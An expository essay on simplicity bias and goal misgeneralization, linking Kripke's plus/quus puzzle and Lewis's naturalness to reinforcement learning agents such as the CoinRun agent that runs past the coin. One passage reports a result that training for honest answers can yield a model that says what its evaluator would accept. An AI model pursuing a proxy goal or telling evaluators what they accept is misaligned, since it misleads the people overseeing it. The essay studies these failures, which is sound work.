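# Simplicity Bias and the Choice Between Goals That Fit the Same Training

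## Background: goals that the same training fits equally well

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to arrive at a simple solution, by some stated measure, when several solutions fit its training. It matters for the goals of artificial agents because an agent trains in a limited range of situations, and many different goals would have earned the same scores from its designers there. In other situations, those goals can lead to very different actions. Predicting which goal the agent will act on therefore requires more than the training record, and people often propose using simplicity to help make that prediction.

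The problem is older than machine learning. Its best-known form comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), in which an imagined skeptic denies that any fact about a speaker settles which rule the speaker has been following. Kripke considered the likely replies, including an appeal to simplicity, and rejected them. Experiments with neural networks have repeatedly found that they favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well, and the favoured solution often serves a goal nobody intended. It is an open question whether such a preference answers the skeptic or only raises the same problem in another form.

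### A speaker who has only added small numbers

Suppose a woman has done a great many additions in her life, and every number in them was below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The skeptic tells her that she should have said 5. By "plus", the skeptic suggests, she has always meant a different function, called quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition, with ⊕ as the sign for quus:

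x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus agree on every sum in her past, so none of her past answers favours one over the other. (Some retellings make 57 the largest number she has met, which is slightly off. By the formula 57 ⊕ 1 is 5, so a single past sum with 57 in it would already have separated the two functions.)

The skeptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the challenge, the skeptic also grants her a perfect memory and full access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. Her past answers don't settle this, since they fit quus too.

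The example also works without numbers. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen repeats Kripke's variant with the word "table". A speaker may always have meant "tabair" by "table", where "tabair" covers any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair that is. If the speaker learned the word without thinking about the Eiffel Tower, their history fits both meanings.

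More experience rules out particular rivals but always leaves others. If the woman adds 68 and 57 and gets 125, quus as defined above no longer fits her record. But the skeptic can redefine quus so that it starts to differ from addition just past the largest numbers she has added, and can do so again after every new sum, since she will only ever do finitely many.

### An agent that has always found the coin on the right

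*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level. A program can generate as many levels as needed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Getting the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. An agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to reach the right-hand end would make the same moves in every one of those levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

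The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores instead of worked examples. The *reward* is the score that the designers' program assigns at each step, based on what happens. The *return* is the total reward over a whole attempt at a level. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so reaching the coin sooner is better. A *policy* specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return. The *training distribution* is the set of levels that can come up in training and how often each does. In the modified CoinRun, the obstacle courses vary widely, but the coin and wall are always arranged the same way.

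A goal here is a rule for assigning reward, such as "ten points for touching the coin" or "ten points for reaching the right-hand end". The *intended goal* is the one the designers want the agent to pursue, in training and outside it. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour during training. There is usually more than one proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that their agent might equally have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and they needed extra experiments to distinguish this from simply moving right.

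Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal can suggest more than the evidence supports. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) deliberately use the term in a weak sense. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as doing well at that goal there. The system need not represent the goal internally or want anything. By this definition, a policy can be consistent with several goals at once, and during training the CoinRun agent is consistent with at least three.

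*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of ability using an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner bot always shows the agent that order. When the agent's view is flipped upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of ability. When it is paired with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it still avoids every obstacle but follows the bot and incurs repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct throughout, as it was in CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user gives the system is itself a poor stand-in for what they want.

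That leaves *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in a learner, apart from the data, makes it generalise one way and not another. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic definition, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that consistency alone never suffices to choose. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) draws the same consequence from the finiteness of the training sample: a learner with no inductive bias could not generalise at all. The nearest-neighbour method shows a bias in the open. It answers a new question by looking up the most similar training examples and going by their answers, so its whole bias is the assumption that similar cases have similar answers, plus a choice of what counts as similar. In a neural network the bias comes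 from the architecture and the training algorithm, and it is much harder to state. (The *Primer* also counts deliberate changes to the training data. For goals it is cleaner to keep these apart, because new data can change which goals are tied, while the learner's own bias works among goals that are.)

A learner needs a bias, but the one it has may not be good. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* gives the extreme case. For any set of examples, at least one generalisation fits them all but gets every new case wrong, and a learner could be biased towards that one.

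### Sorting levels by whether they separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a level-by-level test for whether two goals look the same in training.

Take a level, the intended goal R and a proxy goal R̃. Collect all the policies that are optimal in that level under the proxy goal. If every one of them is also optimal under the intended goal, the level is *non-distinguishing*. In symbols, with V for expected return and θ for the level:

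argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

where argmax picks out the policies π with the highest return. If instead at least one of the proxy-optimal policies falls short of the best possible intended return by more than some amount C, the level is *C-distinguishing*. With C set to zero, every level falls into exactly one of the two classes. With a larger C some levels belong to neither, because chasing the proxy there costs something, though never more than C.

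The definitions deliberately treat the two goals unequally. They consider only whether pursuing the proxy can reduce the intended reward. For example, a level might have two equally short routes to the coin, with a proxy goal that rewards reaching the coin by the upper one. An agent that takes the lower route does badly by the proxy and perfectly well by the intended goal. The level is still non-distinguishing, because an agent that always takes the upper route loses no intended reward, so training does not discourage the proxy goal.

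In one of the environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls. The intended goal gives 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal gives 1 point for the first visit to the top-left corner. The attempt ends when the mouse gets the cheese or after 128 steps.

When the cheese is in the corner, the level is non-distinguishing because any shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese. This holds even if walls seal off the corner, since no policy can then earn reward under either goal and all policies are equally good. When the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the level is distinguishing because a policy can be optimal under the proxy goal of reaching the corner without ever reaching the cheese. If the mouse can reach the corner, it can go there and stay until time runs out. If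 it can't, every policy is equally good under the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese.

That last case is why the full name of the class is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". Some proxy-optimal policies lose intended reward there, but others might run into the cheese on the way to the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is away from the corner but behind walls, because no behaviour could have earned the reward. When measuring, the researchers use a shortcut and check only whether the cheese is outside the corner.

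Even this is hard in richer tasks. In another of their environments, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening chests earns reward, but the proxy goal also includes collecting keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a mouse with the proxy goal behaves almost as it should, because it needs nearly all the keys anyway. It may still collect some of them earlier than is best, and how much reward it loses depends on the layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "approximately non-distinguishing" and sort them by counting keys and chests.

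The procedure works only when both goals are written down. We can check whether "reach the corner" fits the training as well as "reach the cheese", but we can't check a proxy goal that nobody has thought of. Finding many levels that distinguish one proxy from the intended goal doesn't rule out other proxies.

### How rare distinguishing levels let a proxy through

Training distributions often contain a few distinguishing levels, and one might hope that a few are enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that they need not be. Four quantities come into their Theorem 1:

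- α is the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing; the rest are non-distinguishing.
- β is the same share after deployment, and is larger than α.
- ε is the precision of training. The final policy's average return lies within ε of the best possible on the training distribution.
- C is the loss that makes a level count as distinguishing. Returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

According to the theorem, whenever α ≤ ε, some policy passes training under the intended goal but is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment. In deployment, that policy's return under the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible.

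The proof consists of building such a policy. In each distinguishing level, let it follow one of the proxy-optimal behaviours that lose more than C; by definition there is one. In all other levels, let it follow any proxy-optimal behaviour. Now add up what this costs in training. In the non-distinguishing levels the cost is zero, because proxy-optimal behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal there. In the distinguishing levels the cost is at most 1 each, since returns cannot go below 0 or above 1. The average shortfall is therefore at most α × 1, and if α is no bigger than ε the policy is within tolerance. In deployment the same policy loses more than C in a share β of levels, hence more than βC on average. (The construction stitches together different behaviours for different levels, so it needs a policy that can see which level it is in. The theorem assumes this.)

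Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely training levels, each with a best possible return of 1. Ten of them are distinguishing, so α is 0.01, and training is accurate to 0.02. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere earns 1 in 990 levels and, at worst, 0 in the other ten, for an average of 0.99. The shortfall from the best possible average is 0.01, which is within the 0.02 tolerance, so the policy passes. Suppose the agent is then deployed where 90% of levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy loses more than half the available return in each of those levels. The same policy now loses more than 0.45 on average.

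The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but stricter than many real cases need, because it assumes the worst case and a proxy-seeker often collects some intended reward by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, an agent that kept moving right without seeking the coin still picked it up in 59% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. If the average loss per distinguishing level is ℓ, the training shortfall is αℓ, and the policy passes when αℓ ≤ ε. The table applies this condition to the 1,000 levels and the tolerance of 0.02, for a proxy-seeker that earns nothing in distinguishing levels and for one that earns 0.6.

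| Distinguishing levels in 1,000 | Shortfall if it earns 0 there | Shortfall if it earns 0.6 there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (passes) | 0 (passes) |
| 10 | 0.010 (passes) | 0.004 (passes) |
| 20 | 0.020 (passes) | 0.008 (passes) |
| 30 | 0.030 (fails) | 0.012 (passes) |
| 50 | 0.050 (fails) | 0.020 (passes) |
| 60 | 0.060 (fails) | 0.024 (fails) |

So a policy that pursues a proxy goal is harder to rule out if it sometimes succeeds by accident. The fewer points it loses in cases where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions, the more of those cases training must include before the scores exclude it.

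### Exact ties and near ties

Two goals are *training-equivalent* when pursuing either earns the same reward on the training distribution. The top row of the table is an *exact tie*, with no distinguishing levels, so a policy that pursues the proxy gets a perfect score. The other rows marked as passes are *near ties*, in which a policy that pursues the proxy loses some reward, but the loss is smaller than the precision of training.

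Quus and plus are exactly tied for the woman who has only added numbers below 57. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are also exactly tied in the training levels of Langosco and colleagues. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes another exact tie, which arises when a system is trained to answer honestly by having an evaluator grade its answers. The goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would accept" earn the same reward as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. The paper proves that such training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, even when every evaluation during training was correct.

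Near ties are probably the more common kind outside the laboratory, and they can be hard to spot because the data does contain evidence against the proxy. In a small grid game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection from monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps. Monsters are almost always around during those steps, so "prefer shields always" does about as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". The agent eats some apples and gets no points for shields, so in principle it has the information to tell these goals apart, but the difference in score is small. In longer episodes the agent destroys the monsters, and the shields are useless from then on.

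Designers can break a near tie by training more precisely. In the worked example, training accurate to 0.005 instead of 0.02 would exclude the proxy-seeker that loses 0.01. More precision cannot break an exact tie, because a policy that loses nothing on the training distribution passes at every ε, including zero. Longer training on the same levels may still change which goal the agent ends up with, but not because of a difference in scores. Breaking an exact tie requires a new kind of level, just as distinguishing the skeptic's first version of quus from addition requires a sum with a number of 57 or more.

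The precision ε is also harder to control than it looks, because measuring how far a policy falls short of the best possible return requires knowing that return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute it for their mazes by finding shortest paths. Without such special knowledge, they estimate it as the highest return the agent has so far reached in a level, but this estimate was misleading in the keys-and-chests task. Breaking ties also requires a reward signal that is correct in the rare levels where the goals call for different behavior. The researchers assume the signal is correct there but concede that it may not be in practice. They also study a training method that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, which makes the rare distinguishing levels common in training.

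### What the scores leave undecided

Theorem 1 shows that training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy, but not that this is likely. It models training as a procedure that may return any policy within ε of the best, and it shows that at least one policy in that set pursues the proxy. The policy that pursues the intended goal is also in the set, with a shortfall of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias".

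With 1,000 levels and a tolerance of 0.02, the set also includes a policy that fetches the coin in 980 levels and stands still in the other 20, for any choice of the 20. It includes one that fetches the coin except in levels with exactly seven obstacles, if those levels are rare enough. Nobody worries about these policies, and hardly anyone would expect a neural network to learn one, but people do worry about the policy that runs to the right. That policy does at least as well in training, since running to the right in the modified CoinRun doesn't lower the training score at all, while standing still in 20 levels lowers it by 0.02. The tolerance admits the standing-still policies too, so the reason they seem far-fetched has to come from the learner.

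Shah and colleagues make the general point that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the parameters' starting values, so two runs of the same training could in principle produce different goals. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, though, the proxy behaviour was consistent across several random seeds, so the outcome there depended mostly on the inductive biases.

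*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on predicting which way the bias will go, that is, how an agent with a given training pipeline will behave in environments it has never seen. The paper studies this empirically, testing more than 100 pipelines in over 250 environments each. Langosco and colleagues offered a more general expectation. They list two requirements for goal misgeneralization: training varied enough to produce robust abilities, and a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost any realistic task can easily meet both, but meeting them does not imply that the agent learns the proxy. They argue that this depends mostly on whether the bias makes the proxy easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it yields reward more often along the way, or because it relies on features that are "simpler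 or more favored by the inductive biases of the model".

When several goals fit the same training, forecasters could use how simple each goal is to predict which one a network will learn, provided they can measure simplicity without first looking at what the network learned. Calling a goal "more favored by the inductive biases" only restates the outcome, because an inductive bias is by definition whatever does the favoring.

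## What simplicity is asked to settle, and Kripke's objection

The question "Which goal does the agent have?" can mean at least three things, and an appeal to simplicity that works for one may be useless for another.

Someone who asks this question may want to *predict* what the agent will do in new situations. For the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, that meant predicting where it would go when the coin was moved.

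Someone else may want to know what makes a goal the agent's own, which is a question of *constitution*. Suppose the researchers had deleted the agent after training, before anyone moved a coin. There would be nothing left to predict, but one could still ask whether the agent had been pursuing the coin or the right-hand end, and which fact about it made that so. Candidates include its parameters, its training history and what it would have done in other levels.

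The question of *correctness* is which goal the designers meant, and therefore what counts as a mistake. An agent that runs past the coin may be very good at reaching the right-hand end. It is making a mistake only because its designers meant it to get the coin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction for sums. As the sum of 68 and 57, 125 is arithmetically correct whatever anyone means by "plus". Whether it is the right answer to "what is 68 plus 57?" depends on which function the speaker means by the word.

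A satisfactory reply to Kripke's skeptic has to name the fact that makes it true that the woman meant plus, and that fact has to justify her in answering 125. The justification depends on there being such a fact, since a meaning she never had could not determine what she ought to say. The skeptic does not object to someone who only predicts that she will keep giving sums.

### Why being simpler is not enough

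The definition of quus needs a special clause that the definition of plus does not. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, so it is natural to conclude in the same way that the woman meant plus.

Kripke answers this on pages 37 to 39 of his book, and he does so without disputing that plus is simpler. He mentions that simplicity may be relative or hard to define, and that a Martian might find quus the simpler function. He allows that these points may have merit and sets them aside, because he thinks the appeal would fail even if everyone agreed on a measure and plus won by it. Green (2021), in *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein*, quotes the central passage. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

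1. Simplicity can help us decide between competing hypotheses.
2. It can do so only if we already understand what each hypothesis states. Simplicity can "never tell us what the competing hypotheses are".
3. According to the skeptic, there is no fact as to whether the woman meant plus or quus, and so no fact for either hypothesis to state.
4. Calling one of them more probable because it is simpler therefore takes for granted exactly what the skeptic denies.

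Kripke contrasts this with hypotheses about electrons, an example that the course handout *The paradox and the solution* (2020) summarises. We cannot observe electrons directly, so if two hypotheses about them fit all the experiments, we may have to rely on simplicity to choose between them. A higher being who could see electrons would not need simplicity, because it could just look. Kripke's example of such a being illustrates that there is something there to see.

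The same being also knows everything the woman has ever thought and done. The skeptic claims that it still finds nothing that makes her someone who meant plus rather than quus. Simplicity is useful to us in the electron case because our access to the facts is limited, but the skeptic has already given the being unlimited access.

Not everyone reads Kripke this way, and whether simplicity could help answer the skeptic depends on the reading. Hannah Ginsborg thinks the skeptic argues first about knowledge. On her reading, no evidence the woman could obtain would justify her in claiming that she meant plus, so she does not know how she ought to answer, and someone who lacks that knowledge means nothing by the word. If that were the argument, simplicity might help answer it, because simplicity is one of the things that ordinarily justify a belief when direct evidence runs out. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's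 Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), a chapter in a collection edited by Verheggen, defends the more usual reading. Kripke calls the all-knowing being "merely a dramatic device". Without the device, the argument is that some fact about her mental life, dispositions or social history would have to constitute her meaning addition, and that no such fact does. Neither premise is about evidence, so a better way of weighing evidence cannot rebut them. Kripke's text seems to favour this reading.

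### Why prediction escapes

The argument applies directly to constitution. It also applies to correctness, because the skeptic can ask what makes it true that the designers meant one thing rather than another by "get the coin", just as he can for any other fact about meaning.

Predictions are different because we understand what they state before anyone mentions simplicity. "The agent will run to the right-hand end" and "the agent will go to the coin" state different things, and a being who knew all the facts, including future ones, could see which is true. We can therefore use simplicity to help choose between them, as a physicist would with two hypotheses about electrons.

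Simplicity may be more useful for predicting what training will produce than it is in physics. A physicist who prefers the simpler theory needs some reason to think that nature is simple. Someone forecasting the result of training can make the causal claim that a given procedure, applied to a given network, tends to produce solutions that are simple by a given measure. Experiments can show that this claim is false. Kripke's argument gives no reason to distrust the claim, though it may well be false of a particular learner.

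Forecasters can also go on talking about goals without settling what constitutes one. In the weak sense that Shah and colleagues use, to say that an agent will pursue the right-hand end is just to say that its behaviour will be consistent with that goal. *The paradox and the solution* compares Kripke's skeptic with an instrumentalist about science, who uses simplicity to choose between theories while denying that any of them describes a hidden reality. Someone can be an instrumentalist about an agent's goals and still predict its behaviour very well. (The skeptic could go on to ask what the forecaster means by "coin". But that doubt applies equally to every statement in every science, so it isn't a special problem for predictions about agents.)

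### Treating meanings as scientific posits

Green thinks Kripke dismissed simplicity too quickly. His reply depends on whether explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and intentions is ordinary causal explanation, like biologists' explanations that mention mitochondria. If it is, then "she means plus" and "she means quus" are two theories about why she behaves as she does, and both fit her past answers. Green counts one theory as simpler than another when it needs fewer posits or fewer assumptions that nothing has yet vindicated. The quus theory is presumably less simple, since it needs an account of why 57 should matter to her.

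Green answers step 2 by saying that we understand the hypotheses well enough, because each explains her behaviour differently. Nobody has to show in advance how a meaning could satisfy the skeptic's requirements. If the best explanation of what people do includes meanings, that is enough reason to believe in them, and the skeptic was wrong about what meanings must be like. Green adds that facts about meaning depend on more basic physical facts, so two worlds with all the same basic facts would also be the same in what people mean. He concedes that one could say this of things that don't exist, and he thinks we should believe in meanings because they explain so much.

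This is persuasive for rival theories that predict different behaviour. If the woman had meant the original quus, she would probably have said 5, and the theory that she meant plus explains why she didn't. But Kripke also lets the skeptic redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for her to have any disposition to add. Both theories then explain everything she would ever do equally well, and only simplicity is left to separate them. Green can insist that they still posit different states of her mind, but the skeptic will ask what makes those states different. The comparison with mitochondria helps less here, because we have a fair idea of what it takes for a cell to contain them.

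Green's reply is also open to an objection. If explanations by beliefs and intentions are purely causal, then calling a speaker's answer correct adds nothing to the explanation of her behaviour beyond how likely she is to give that answer. Some philosophers hold that such explanations also involve standards of correctness that no statistics can replace. Green has a separate answer to them that does not rely on simplicity. An interpreter always has to assume that a speaker has many other thoughts, most of them true, and can use those thoughts to settle what she means by "plus". On this view, the skeptic has no good reason to forbid this.

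Green mentions other philosophers who appeal to simplicity. Allan Gibbard and Richard Feldman appeal to the relative simplicity of plus without treating meanings as empirical posits, and Peter Ludlow uses simplicity for a narrower puzzle about the rules by which people process grammar. Kusch (2006) discusses the simplicity response and three others in *Other responses*, a chapter of a book-length defence of Kripke's skeptic. Some critics look for faults in Kripke's specific arguments and others build improved versions of the positions he attacked, but Kusch concludes that neither strategy succeeds. Anyone who offers simplicity only as a reason to believe that she meant plus still has to explain what makes that belief true.

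### Lewis: naturalness as part of the fact

David Lewis's proposal avoids that difficulty by treating simplicity as part of what makes an answer correct, rather than as evidence for it. Similarly, when two chess players finish a tournament level on points, the rules may award the title to the one who faced stronger opponents, and her opponents' strength is then part of what makes her the champion. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) gives a similar role to "naturalness". Some properties, such as being green, mark real similarities among things, while others, such as being "grue" (roughly, green before a certain date and blue after it), group things that have little in common. Lewis takes this difference to be objective and a matter of degree.

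He argues that we need it because behaviour alone cannot determine what anyone believes or wants. We can describe a person by two functions. C gives the probability they assign to each possible world, and V gives how desirable that world would be for them. An interpretation fits if, whatever the person has observed, they do what has the highest expected value by C and V. We can then group together the worlds in which the person observes and does exactly the same things. Fit depends only on each group's total probability and its probability-weighted average value, so we can swap both the probabilities and the values of two worlds in the same group without changing the fit.

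Suppose a man posts food to a friend abroad and will never hear what became of it. In one possible world it nourishes the friend, and in another it poisons him. The man's experiences and actions are identical in both.

| Interpretation of the man | Food nourishes: probability, value | Food poisons: probability, value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly | 0.9, 10 | 0.1, 0 | 9 |
| Murderous | 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 10 | 9 |

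The murderous interpretation explains why he posted the parcel just as well as the kindly one does, and nothing else he might do would count against it. This is different from the case of two goals that fit the same training equally well, since those may still lead to different behavior in a new level. Lewis admits that his model leaves a lot out, including intentions, changes in basic values and limits on logical ability, but he conjectures that adding them would not remove the problem.

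Something other than fit must therefore rule out the perverse interpretations. Lewis proposes a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that give people beliefs and desires that are reasonable for someone who has lived their life. A belief or desire is reasonable partly because its content is not too unnatural. Lewis compares the desire to live long with the desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. On this view, if both desires fit equally well, a person has the first because it is more natural.

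Lewis treats quus in the same way. The naive reply to the skeptic is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means doing something different, and nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to do something different. Lewis thinks this reply is correct, provided that a theory of properties can justify the word "same". Neither function is perfectly natural, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", so if everything about her fits both, she means plus. She could mean quus, but only by making a special effort, such as explicitly resolving to start quadding tomorrow.

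This directly answers Kripke's step 3. "She means plus" now means that plus belongs to the interpretation that scores best on fit, naturalness and the rest of charity taken together. A being who knew all the facts would know how natural each function is, and so would find the difference that the skeptic says is missing. Lewis calls the preference for natural contents a "constitutive constraint". He explicitly denies that it is a psychological observation that people tend to think about natural properties, or a hopeful assumption for use when evidence is short.

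In Lewis's scheme, the naturalness of a content does not depend on the thinker, but a learner's inductive bias is a fact about the learner. The bias can therefore matter only through fit, by affecting what the learner is disposed to do. When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, "get the coin" fits its behaviour badly and may be rejected for that reason, however natural a goal it is. Naturalness matters most when several goals fit the agent's whole set of dispositions.

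### Williams's objection: words that refer to numbers

Lewis's theory needs a way to compare how natural two properties are. He holds that physics discovers the perfectly natural properties. In later work, he counts other properties as less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the perfectly natural ones. The comparison looks easy for plus and quus, but nobody knows how to define "coin" or "right-hand end of the level" in terms of fundamental physics, let alone which definition would be longer. Even if Lewis is right that naturalness helps to determine an agent's goal, people could not use his measure to find out whether that goal is the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

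Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that the measure can also give absurd results. He considers a version of Lewis's theory in which an interpretation of a language fits if it makes true all the platitudes that speakers accept. If speakers of a tiny language accept only the sentences "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog", both are true in an interpretation that contains only the numbers 0 and 1 and applies "dog" to 0. A theorem of Leon Henkin's guarantees a similar interpretation for any consistent theory in standard first-order logic. If our platitudes are compatible with there being only finitely many things, some interpretation makes them all true while every name refers to a number.

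Such an interpretation sounds very unnatural, but it has a maximum length. It involves finitely many numbers, so one could write it out in full by listing which numbers each predicate applies to. The list would use some number *m* of logical connectives, which may be enormous but doesn't depend on what matter is made of.

The length of the ordinary interpretation does depend on that. To state it in Lewis's preferred terms, one has to define "dog" by way of the most basic particles. In a world just like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, the definition of "dog" is longer. Each further layer of particles makes it longer again, and with enough layers its length must exceed *m*. People in that world talk and behave exactly as we do, but the numerical interpretation is more natural than the ordinary one and fits equally well. By Lewis's theory, then,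 their words do not refer to dogs and tables.

Williams calls these worlds Pythagorean and raises three objections to having to accept them. First, it is very hard to believe that what people refer to could depend on unknown structure far below the level of quarks. Second, the actual world might be Pythagorean, since nobody knows whether *m* is larger or smaller than the length of the ordinary interpretation. Third, even if it is not, we have no grounds for saying so, and therefore no grounds for thinking that our words mean what we take them to mean.

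Williams's objection undermines the general theory that supports Lewis's verdict on addition and quaddition. It doesn't dispute the verdict itself, since Williams grants for the sake of argument that addition is more natural. The objection assumes that fit is a matter of making platitudes true and that perfectly natural properties occur only at the bottom level of physics. Williams leaves open whether Lewis's other account of language, which starts from conventions about when to utter a sentence, has the same problem.

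### Attempts at repair

In a later paper, *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) looks for a version of the theory that avoids these results. One option is to allow perfectly natural properties at higher levels, such as in geology or biology. Definitions of everyday terms would then start from properties much closer to everyday things. But we would be revising our whole picture of the world's basic structure to suit a theory of language, and it is still unclear how to define words for artefacts, or everyday verbs, in terms of the special sciences.

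Another is to stop measuring definitions and take it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others. The difficulty is that Lewis's theory has to rank whole interpretations. Williams gives an example with three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human", and three interpretations, A, B and C:

| Predicate | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | A | B | C |
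| tree | B | C | A |
| human | C | A | B |

A does better than B on two of the three predicates, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. Knowing which property is more natural for each predicate therefore does not tell us which interpretation is best overall. Lengths of definitions avoid this problem because we can add them up.

The theory could also measure simplicity in some ordinary language such as English. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015), also try to rework Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, without perfectly natural properties. Williams finds the choice of English hard to defend, because nothing seems to justify choosing it over French or Mandarin. If French speakers applied "vert" to a range of colours slightly bluer than green, the theory would wrongly favour green as its meaning. And creatures in a distant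 environment could presumably refer to things for which English has no words. Williams thinks that refinements could meet some of these problems, but that any choice of language will look arbitrary. That may be acceptable unless reference is supposed to explain something, since an arbitrary list of favoured properties is unlikely to explain it.

Williams last considers letting words inherit their meanings from thoughts. If English speakers have a convention of saying "that square is red" only when they have a belief about that very square and redness, they can hardly be interpreted as talking about numbers. But for plus and quus, the same problem then arises for thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the skeptic's arguments apply to anything with content, mental or not. If the woman means plus by "plus" because she was thinking of plus,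 the skeptic will ask what made it plus that she was thinking of. Lewis had brought in naturalness to answer this question for both thought and language.

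## Choosing a measure of simplicity

Forecasters need less from a measure of simplicity than Lewis did. They only need to know which measurable properties of a goal correlate with what learners end up doing, not how natural the goal really is. But they have to choose the measure in advance, because it is easy to find one afterwards that fits the outcome. If the CoinRun agent had gone for the coin, someone could have said that the coin was the simpler goal because it is one small object, while the end of a level looks different every time.

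There is no agreed measure of simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* reports a common worry that judgments of simplicity are "irredeemably subjective", and surveys half a dozen families of measures. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, likewise finds no consensus on what "simple" means for neural networks. He lists about half a dozen rival definitions, though he expects them to agree closely except on specially constructed functions. Even if they do on average, two goals that fit the same training can be so close in simplicity that a small disagreement between measures decides which counts as simpler.

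### Counting symbols in two languages

The most general candidate is *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a chosen programming language. For a function such as addition, it is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No program can calculate description length for every object, so people approximate it, for instance by measuring how much a file can be compressed.

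How simple a rule is depends on the programming language chosen. Consider two toy languages, P and Q. Both have numerals, variables, subtraction, the sign <, the words "and", "if", "then" and "else", and a word "let" for introducing new signs. P also has + built in, while Q has ⊕, Kripke's sign for quus, instead. Every word, sign and numeral counts as one symbol, and brackets don't count.

| Function | Program in P | Program in Q |
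|---|---|---|
| plus | x + y (3 symbols) | x − (0 − y) (5 symbols) |
| quus | if x < 57 and y < 57 then x + y else 5 (14 symbols) | x ⊕ y (3 symbols) |

In P, plus is shorter by 11 symbols. In Q, quus is shorter by 2, because Q has no sign for addition and a programmer has to subtract a negative number instead. Someone might find a program for quus in P with fewer than 14 symbols, but plus would still be shorter in P and quus in Q, because no three-symbol program computes quus in P or plus in Q. Kripke's Martian, who finds quus simpler than plus, may simply think in Q.

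The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*. Let U and V be any two languages in which one can program whatever a computer can do, and write K_U(x) for the description length of x in U. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which is a U program that reads V programs and runs them. Putting it in front of any V program gives a U program that does the same thing and is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters and does not depend on x.

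For P and Q, each interpreter is a single line (assume that both languages also have some way of repeating steps, so that the theorem applies):

let a ⊕ b be if a < 57 and b < 57 then a + b else 5 (19 symbols, put in front of Q programs to run them in P)
let a + b be a − (0 − b) (10 symbols, put in front of P programs to run them in Q)

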